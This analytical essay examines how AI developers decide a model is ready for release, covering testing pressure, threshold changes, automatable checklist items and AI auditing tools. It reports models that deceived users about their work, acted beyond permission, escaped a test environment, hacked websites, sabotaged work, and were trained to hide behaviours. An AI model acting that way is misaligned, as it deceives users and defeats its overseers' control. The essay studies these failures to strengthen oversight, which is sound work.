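For AI companies, the evidence of pressure comes mostly from employees and journalists. OpenAI launched the original GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. In the Washington Post article *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test*, Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski (2024) reported that the team testing for catastrophic risks had squeezed its tests into about a week, and that colleagues had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. One member of the testing team said they had enough time to finish the tests, but that this was not the best way to do them. OpenAI denied cutting corners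 but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment, resigned that week and accused the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). His complaint covered several years, so it is not evidence of a specific problem with GPT-4o's tests.

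*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Criddle, 2025), published in the Financial Times in April 2025, cited eight people familiar with the process and reported that OpenAI staff and outside groups now had days to test models, when they once had months. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months before its release in 2023, and one tester said that some dangerous abilities came to light only after two months. For a model due in 2025, some testers had less than a week.

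OpenAI replied that it had become more efficient, partly by automating tests. Four days after the article appeared, it wrote in its new Preparedness Framework that it was releasing better models more often than ever and needed tests that could keep up. Computers can run in an afternoon tests that once took people weeks, but automation saves time mainly on questions that somebody has already written. It helps much less when a person has to spend weeks finding out what a model can do. Two weeks later, OpenAI released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

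### Warnings from staff in 2026

David Robinson helped write OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models. In October 2026 he resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*.

Robinson argued that OpenAI relies on trial and error, releasing systems and improving the safeguards when problems appear. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable. He praised his former colleagues' intelligence and effort but thought OpenAI was not taking enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next". Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (2026) explains that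 he wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use slow planning and layers of backup so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

This criticizes the whole method, and it would still apply if OpenAI had run every planned test before every launch. In *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), OpenAI told Reuters that it keeps its models within what it can safely manage and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down".

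The following month, the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported the views of more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought executives no longer grasped how serious the risks were.

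OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more security work.

Robinson criticised under his own name and had first-hand knowledge, which makes his account more useful than most. Mills's sources are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a journalist than satisfied ones, so her report can't show how common these fears are. It also describes what staff fear executives will do, which is weaker evidence than a record of bad decisions. Those fears still matter for certification, because employees who expect their managers to ignore them have less reason to raise doubts.

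### What OpenAI held back

Some evidence supports OpenAI's reply to Robinson. Heath (2026) reported in TIME, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that in August 2026, after an unreleased model had escaped its test environment, the company paused some advanced training and moved resources to safety. The pause covered about two weeks of the training that prepares models for release, and Constantin reported that OpenAI also put its largest training run on hold.

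OpenAI paused again in September, after disclosing that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions and in some cases entered government websites without permission. It said it would resume training its most advanced models "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". According to OpenAI, the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October.

Stopping expensive training sets a developer back, particularly while competitors continue. However, both pauses were short and applied to training rather than release. OpenAI released Astra to the public on 3 September, 16 days after it announced the first pause.

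The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is more relevant, because OpenAI gave up a launch that it had planned for October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it did badly on tests of alignment, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had got worse than its predecessor in two areas:

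- **Deception.** The model was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done.
- **Scope authorisation.** It carried on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes reached for outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

OpenAI's researchers raised these concerns during internal testing. Jain told the press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but it is unclear whether she, the Safety Advisory Group or the company's leadership made the decision, or whether "the bar" was a threshold that OpenAI had set in advance. The test results and the researchers' concerns both seem to have weighed against release, so the case doesn't show which OpenAI would have followed if they had conflicted. It also isn't an example of OpenAI keeping its 2025 promise to block launches on testers' impressions alone, because this model had bad scores.

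Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called the decision a delay. Zeff, however, wrote that OpenAI was abandoning the release and would work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable.

Several circumstances made the decision easier. OpenAI already had new products to sell, having released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). It also announced the decision the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when the industry was under pressure to show that it could control its models. After a summer of public incidents, political pressure can counteract the commercial pressure to release. The case shows that OpenAI can refuse a release, but it is harder to say whether it would do so for a flagship model if it had nothing newer to sell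 and a competitor was about to launch.

### Rewriting the threshold

A company that sets its own thresholds in advance can also rewrite them, and competition gives it a respectable reason.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower the safeguards it requires in an area if another developer releases a highly capable system in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what the other developer has done. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

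There is some sense in this. If criminals can already get dangerous help from a competitor's model, another, more careful model may add little risk. The duty to announce the change also helps, because outsiders can then object.

The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, though. Suppose five developers each judge that their own release would raise the risk of a disaster by 2 per cent. Each could reasonably call this small, but together they would raise the risk by about 10 per cent. The condition about being more careful than the other developer does not help much, because it lets the least careful company set the standard that everyone else has to beat. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the conditions.

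Competitors can influence OpenAI's decisions even without this clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are good enough for a release, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. The framework's three conditions don't apply to this judgement, so a competitor's carelessness could make a release look more acceptable without any public announcement.

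Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had committed the company to pause training if a model's abilities outran its safeguards. In version 3.0, Anthropic stopped promising to do this regardless of what other companies did. The new policy separates the measures Anthropic will take alone from those it recommends for the whole industry, and commits the company to publishing regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

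Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also said that the science of testing had left many thresholds ambiguous, that governments had been slow to act, and that a company could not meet some of the strictest security requirements alone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not have helped anyone if competitors were racing ahead.

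In *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (Perrigo, 2026), Chris Painter of METR welcomed the emphasis on public reporting but worried that, without clear thresholds, the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm. Other critics objected that a promise to pause is worth little if a company withdraws it when keeping it might become expensive.

The timing fits both views, because Anthropic had admitted that same month that its case for ruling out one of the thresholds for Claude Opus 4.6 was weaker than for any earlier model. The company could fairly say its tests no longer gave clear results, and its critics could fairly reply that the threshold was about to matter for the first time.

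Even so, people outside Anthropic could compare the two versions of the policy and argue about the difference. If a certifier had slowly become more lenient over the same three years, they would have had no written copy of her earlier standards to compare with her current ones.

### Wearing down the certifier

A team that doesn't like a certifier's answer can ask again. Suppose she is 90 per cent likely to stand firm each time a manager asks her to reconsider. If managers ask five times, the chance that she never gives way falls to 59 per cent. Repeating a test has a similar effect. A flawed model with a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck has a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten runs. This is easy to remedy for tests, because software can record every run, but nobody records the informal conversations in which managers ask a certifier to reconsider.

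A company's instructions may also limit what its reviewers feel able to ask for. OpenAI expects its Safety Advisory Group to recommend further measures that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is sensible when two measures work equally well, but a reviewer told to avoid disruption may hesitate to propose a three-month delay, even if she thinks only a delay would work.

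A checklist can give some protection to staff who raise problems, depending on how the company uses it. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, held interviews and design workshops with 48 people who worked on AI at 12 technology companies. Participants said that work on fairness often depended on a few committed individuals, who had to push for it despite a culture that rewarded speed. Raising problems could harm these individuals socially or professionally.

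The participants thought a checklist could help these people, because an employee who raises a concern under one of its items is following the company's process, while without it her colleagues would see her as holding everyone up. They thought a checklist could also give a team a legitimate reason to spend time on the question.

Practitioners who worked with Madaio and colleagues expected a checklist to become box-ticking if it reduced difficult questions to yes or no, arrived too late for the team to change anything, or added work that managers did not value. The researchers therefore recommend items that prompt discussion, fit into the team's existing work and have senior staff's support. A manager whose bonus depends only on the launch date has an incentive to rush the discussion.

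Madaio and colleagues studied what practitioners expected and wanted. They did not introduce the checklist at some companies and compare them with others, and they studied fairness rather than catastrophic risks. Their explanation is still plausible, and it fits the disappointing results of surgical checklists in Ontario.

Requiring approval from both the tests and a certifier gives better protection, but the same deadline can weaken both. In the earlier invented example, 15 of every 100 flawed models got past both checks. If a rushed launch reduces the tests' catch rate from 70 to 50 per cent and the certifier's from 50 to 20, 40 get through. To keep the benefit of two checks, a company therefore has to protect each one separately, for instance by fixing the minimum testing time before it announces a date and by letting someone outside the product team set the certifier's pay.

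### The cost of needless delay

Pressure to ship is sometimes useful. A certifier who has to answer for accidents can become too cautious, and a deadline may be the only thing that makes her consider the downsides of waiting.

Delaying a release can do a lot of harm. Suppose a hospital tool would prevent 20 serious medication errors a month, and a certifier wants three more months of testing. The delay would allow 60 errors. If the extra testing has a 10 per cent chance of finding a fault that would have caused 600 serious errors, its expected benefit is also 60 errors prevented, which equals the harm from the delay. If the chance is only 1 per cent, the delay does more harm than good. Few certifiers could estimate that chance precisely, but trying to do so is better than assuming that waiting does no harm.

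NASA needed to delay Challenger only until the weather was warmer, but an AI developer may need months to make a model more honest, and its users may switch to a competitor with weaker safeguards in the meantime. There is also a serious argument for OpenAI's approach of learning from use. A company that releases models in small steps can find faults while the models are still fairly weak, whereas one that waits two years may release a much larger change all at once. Robinson's objection is strongest for models whose first serious failure could be a catastrophe, because a company shouldn't risk such an accident and couldn't learn much from it.

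Delaying a release may also leave much of the danger in place. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and OpenAI's worst accident of 2026 involved a model it had never released. A developer that postpones a launch but keeps using the model internally therefore accepts the drawbacks of delay without removing the risk.

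## Which parts of a readiness decision can be automated

When journalists reported that OpenAI had shortened its safety testing, the company replied that automation had made it more efficient. Automation can protect a check from deadline pressure, since a hurried manager gains little by skipping a ten-minute test that runs by itself. But software will also produce a score for something it can't properly measure, and a team short of time may not examine that score closely.

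### Four conditions

Software can settle an item in a release file by itself if four conditions hold. They come from the cases described so far, not from an established standard.

1. Someone has defined the property before the test runs.
2. The measurement has a known error.
3. The test resembles real use.
4. The company has settled where the line between pass and fail lies.

Someone has to define even a very simple property before a program can check it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz cites an evaluation in which the AI had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only during a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. A program could have checked the connection before every run if someone had put that check on the list.

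A company can judge how far to rely on an automated measurement if it knows how often the measurement is wrong. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation straight after replying. The system flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. If 100 of a million daily conversations were harmful, it would flag about 78 of them and roughly 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flags would be correct. A company could sensibly use these flags to choose which conversations to examine next, but not to ban users automatically.

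The 78 per cent figure also measures agreement with other software, and both systems could miss the same kind of misuse. But Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not.

Tests often differ from real use in ways nobody planned. Air Sight, the vehicle-recognition system for surveillance aircraft, encountered vehicles or conditions not represented in its data. Sridhar and colleagues discovered this only through monitoring after certification. Chatbot developers can narrow the gap between tests and real use by replaying real conversations with a new model, which measures misbehaviour more accurately, according to the research digest *AI safety at the frontier*.

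The threshold for passing can change even when the measurements stay the same. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. A program could have applied either threshold consistently, and the same model could have passed under one and failed under the other.

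Mowshowitz would like developers to honour a threshold even when they think crossing it was harmless, though he accepts they must sometimes loosen their rules. Automation helps a little, because the company can record who changed the threshold in the program and when.

### A release file with ten items

Suppose a company wants to release a new version of a programming assistant that people use a million times a day. The assistant writes and runs code, so it might help criminals break into computers. The release file contains ten items.

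| Item | How to settle it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The tested version is the one the company will release | Automatable | Software can compare digital fingerprints of the model, its instructions and its filters, and any difference is a fail |
| No known failure has returned | Automatable | Each old failure has its own test with an agreed right answer |
| Engineers can restore the old version within ten minutes | Automatable | Software can run the drill on the live system and time it |
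| All the required documents are there | Automatable | Software can check that each one exists, has a date and covers this version, though not that it is frank |
| The assistant refuses at least 98 per cent of requests for malicious code | Automatable with review | An AI grader marks the replies and makes some mistakes, so people need to mark a sample too |
| Monitoring catches misuse at the promised rate | Automatable with review | Engineers measure the rate with planted examples, which may not resemble what criminals do |
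| The tests cover the important risks | Judgement | Software can find rules that have no test, but the rules may leave out a risk |
| The team has explained why the assistant suddenly got worse at finding security flaws | Judgement | Nobody could define a good explanation before seeing the result |
| The assistant can't carry out a serious attack by itself | Judgement, unless it fails much easier tasks | A model that passes the hardest available tests has no measured upper limit |
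| The remaining risk is acceptable | Judgement | Somebody has to choose how much risk to impose on other people |

The items that can be automated are dull, but they catch some serious mistakes. If software compared the fingerprints every night, an engineer would not have to discover an hour before launch that the tests ran on last month's model. Comparing fingerprints would have helped less with GPT-5.5, where everyone knew the safeguards had changed and the missing step was another outside test.

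For items that need review, software does most of the work and people check it for mistakes. Patel and colleagues hoped that their checklist would lead to more automation of this kind. The checklist already suggests anonymising training data by having tools remove personal details and people check for nuances that the tools miss.

The usefulness of an automated item depends on how well people judge what it should cover. Anthropic has filters that are meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 until April 2026 these filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated some 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging.

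Software can easily confirm that a filter is on. But Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 did not cover the contractors' platforms as a source of risk, so a check limited to the public product would have correctly passed. The fault belonged under "the tests cover the important risks", where a person had to ask what other ways there were to access the models.

Anthropic then combined automated screening with human review to check whether anyone had exploited the gap. Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had typed and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams on the same systems. Of the other 440, 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

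Nobody could have read 133 million exchanges, so using a model was reasonable. The result still depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed, and The Next Web's account doesn't mention anyone checking a sample of the transcripts that the model did not flag. Even a large sample would have left considerable uncertainty about how much it missed.

### What no failures in 3,000 trials means

The rule of thumb in the pharmacy example is called the rule of three. After *n* independent trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 divided by *n*.

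The rule of three follows from the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials, which is (1 − *p*)^*n* if the true failure rate is *p*. This chance falls as *p* rises, and the upper bound is the value of *p* at which it reaches 5 per cent. For 3,000 trials, solving (1 − *p*)^3000 = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 0.001, or 0.1 per cent. The number three appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

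Suppose the programming assistant completed 3,000 test tasks without once deleting a user's files by mistake. The true failure rate could be zero or close to it, but the result is also consistent with a rate of 0.1 per cent, which would mean 1,000 users losing files every day if the assistant were used a million times a day.

| Independent trials with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this still allows at a million uses |
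|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

One failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.16 per cent, or 1,600 failures a day. By the same arithmetic, if staff had read 3,000 of the contractors' unflagged exchanges at random and found nothing harmful, as many as 133,000 harmful ones could still have been among the 133 million.

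Software can do this calculation, but it can't determine whether the trials were independent unless someone has recorded how the team made them. The team may have written 100 tasks and used a model to reword each one 30 times. If the assistant treats all the versions of a task alike, the company has only about 100 independent trials. The bound is then 3 per cent, which allows up to 30,000 failures a day.

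Marking errors also affect the bound, which doubles to 0.2 per cent if the marking software detects only half of the deleted files. More trials cannot make up for tasks that are too unlike real work. Test folders are often small and tidy, while a real user may keep ten years of family photographs next to the code.

None of this determines whether a 0.1 per cent bound is good enough, because that depends on how serious the failure is. The bound is probably good enough for misspelled comments in the code, but almost certainly not for a failure that makes users lose their files.

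### Using AI to investigate a model

The items that need judgement take up most of a certifier's time, so companies have a reason to try AI on them too. Part of this work is looking for faults that no test covers. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described three AI agents that could do some of this.

An investigator agent played the game in which three of four human teams had found a model's hidden objective. Working alone under realistic conditions, it succeeded 13 per cent of the time, and it often failed because it stuck to an early idea. The success rate rose to 42 per cent when many copies worked in parallel and another process combined their findings. A second agent built tests for behaviour that researchers had specified, and in 88 per cent of runs its test could tell models with the behaviour from models without it. A third agent held hundreds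 of conversations at once and found 7 of 10 planted faults, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

Anthropic acknowledged that it had developed the investigator on the same game it used to measure success, which may have inflated the results. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues followed with a broader test, *AuditBench*, in March 2026. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty, and then trained the models not to admit it. An agent that could only talk to the models identified the behaviour about 37 per cent of the time. With the best tools, which used another model to generate a wide variety of prompts, it succeeded slightly more than half the time.

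These figures overstate how useful the agent would be to a certifier. The agent could submit up to ten guesses for each model, and Sheshadri and colleagues counted a success if any guess was right. A certifier would have to work out which guess to believe.

The agent was good at finding behaviour that appeared in nearly every conversation, such as flattery, but it often missed behaviour that depended on the situation, such as a model praising ideas lavishly only when the user seemed to work at Anthropic. Sometimes the agent ignored the right evidence after a tool had found it, or mistook a harmless oddity for the hidden fault. Better tools would therefore help only if agents also got better at using them.

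Asking the models directly was not a reliable alternative. Before they were trained to conceal their hidden behaviour, one group admitted it in response to about 51 per cent of questions and the other to about 9 per cent. After the most effective version of that training, the rates fell to about 2 and 1 per cent.

AI has made more progress on tests where each attempt clearly succeeds or fails than on searches for unknown faults, where an investigator gets no such signal. Anthropic pays outsiders to find ways round its filters against biological weapons, and hundreds have taken part. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that could match or exceed their combined findings. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an automated system met the goal in October, almost three months early. Anthropic made the comparison itself, but the result is plausible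 because software can try an attack, check whether it got past the filter, and repeat the process thousands of times.

An auditor might also study a model's internal activity for evidence that does not depend on what the model writes. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability researchers have shifted from trying to fully explain how models work to safety uses that could produce results within 6 to 18 months. Tools that translate internal activity into text already support some of the company's monitoring, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

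These tools are increasingly needed because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. If this trend continues, an AI auditor that mostly reads transcripts would miss more.

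### Using AI to question the developer

A certifier also examines the team's argument for release and looks for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. *CoDefeater* (2024) tested whether the language model GPT-3.5 could find defeaters in two real cases without being shown any examples, and concluded that it could help engineers who reviewed its suggestions. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) tested a stronger model. Both models are now so old that the studies are mainly of historical interest.

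Researchers were slower to study how to review a complete argument. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) found that no earlier work had used language models for this. Two later papers deal with objections that a model has already produced. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) is about judging their quality, and *Defeater Cards* (2026) is about describing and managing them.

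A model can write 500 objections to a release in a few minutes, and the team can use another model to answer them all within hours. The person certifying the release would then have a thousand fluent paragraphs to read and no easy way to find the few that matter. They could reduce the pile by accepting only objections that come with a test, such as "give the assistant a folder with two files of the same name", and having software run the tests before anyone reads the objections.

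The most impressive example from 2026 did not start from a written argument at all. For its August risk report, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents, code and staff messages, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The Next Web reports that the model finished in 24 minutes. It found the draft candid on the whole but made three criticisms:

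- One section was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some test material had leaked in.
- Anthropic had removed all mention of an incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment, although it could have published a less detailed version.

The review also revealed that senior people had disagreed about whether to raise the official risk level. A certifier hopes to uncover this kind of undisclosed uncertainty. A model can search every message in a company, which no human reviewer has time to do.

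There are good reasons not to treat the exercise as a replacement for a human certifier. A Claude model was assessing a report on Claude models, a conflict of interest noted in the review. The model could use only what people had written down, so it would have missed an engineer's unspoken doubts. Nobody had planted omissions as a test, so nobody knows how many others there were. The model also had no power over the result. Anthropic called the criticisms fair, said that with more time it would have been worthwhile to address the first two in more detail, and published the report. A certifier with the power to refuse approval could have insisted on the extra time.

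### Relying on machine-written summaries

If AI does more of the reading, the certifier will increasingly base her decisions on summaries written by software. This exposes her to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated result without checking it enough.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed research on how people work with automated systems. People using imperfect decision aids overlooked problems that the software had failed to point out, and followed its advice when it was wrong. Both experts and beginners made these mistakes, as did both teams and individuals, and training and instructions did not prevent them. People were also worse at monitoring automated systems when other tasks competed for their attention, as they would in the week before a launch. The review predates today's language models by more than a decade,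 but people seem at least as likely to trust a fluent summary as a warning light.

An experiment at Anthropic shows what a certifier could miss. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, without training them to hide it. They added two harmless versions and ran a lighter form of Anthropic's usual audit on all five. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, scored them and wrote a summary report. Bowman, who does the same job in the company's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

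Bowman judged all five models correctly. The agent's report and average scores had exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had nearly always recognised the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but it lost this evidence when it combined the notes into a report. The other two saboteurs had average scores much like those of the harmless models, which also behaved erratically at times. Bowman caught these two by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

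Averages can hide a rare fault. Suppose 2,090 conversations score 2 out of 10 for suspicious behaviour and 10 score the full 10. The average is 2.04. A certifier who sees only that number has no reason to worry, although any one of the ten might justify stopping the release.

The experiment was small, with only one expert auditor, and guessing by coin toss would get all five models right about once in 32 attempts. But Bowman was far more certain than a guesser, and rated each of the three saboteurs more than 97 per cent likely to be a saboteur. The agent alone would also have caught all three if the comparison had been with Anthropic's better-behaved public model. Treutlein and colleagues did not test models that hid their sabotage, which would be harder for both the agent and the person to catch.

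The experiment did not measure automation bias, because Bowman knew that saboteurs might be present and went looking for them. A certifier who has read 40 accurate summaries in a row will find it harder to stay suspicious. Since instructions to be careful do little, a company would do better to change how she works. She could read the worst-scoring conversations and write down what she thinks of them before she sees the summary. The company could also occasionally give her a practice file with a serious fault planted in it and record how often she finds the fault, which would give her the quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skill.

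### Whether some parts can never be automated

Many items in a readiness decision are hard to automate only because nobody can measure the relevant property well yet. This may change, so these items don't support the claim, sometimes made by defenders of human certifiers, that software will never be able to judge readiness.

Ruling out a dangerous capability can depend on human judgement when the tests become too easy. In February 2026, after this had happened to its own tests, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR (2026) reviewed this argument in May and thought the survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was so small and people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a no. Based on the risk report alone, METR would probably have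 disagreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the release, including the results of its own evaluations.

In principle, that dispute did not require a human decision. The 16 people were a poor substitute for a measurement. If someone builds a test that is hard enough and close enough to real research, a developer could automate this checklist item until the test becomes too easy for newer models as well. Investigating odd results may also be automated, since an AI agent can already run twenty experiments on possible explanations while an engineer is still planning the first.

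Testing alone cannot settle how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a perfect test showed that a programming assistant would delete the files of exactly 12 users a day and save all the others a total of 40,000 hours of work. People who knew this could still disagree about whether the company should release it.

The company could set a limit in advance, say 20 users a day, and let software check that 12 is below it, but a person would still have chosen the limit. An AI model could choose it instead, perhaps more consistently than people. The users who lose their files could reasonably object that they never agreed to let the model decide. Making the model more accurate would not resolve this objection, which is about who may impose a risk on other people.

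Responsibility also stays with people, because software can't be fired or imprisoned. A legislature could allow software to issue certificates, and the software could give better reasons than many officials do, but an injured user would still hold someone responsible for putting it in charge. That person needs to understand the software well enough to know when to overrule it.

A certifier who stops reading conversations because software reviews them for her will slowly lose her sense of what normal behaviour looks like, and with it the ability to notice when something is wrong. After two years she may be approving releases based on summaries she can no longer judge. Reading a random selection of raw conversations every week could help her avoid this. It would take her a few hours, which the company should include when it estimates how much time automation saves.
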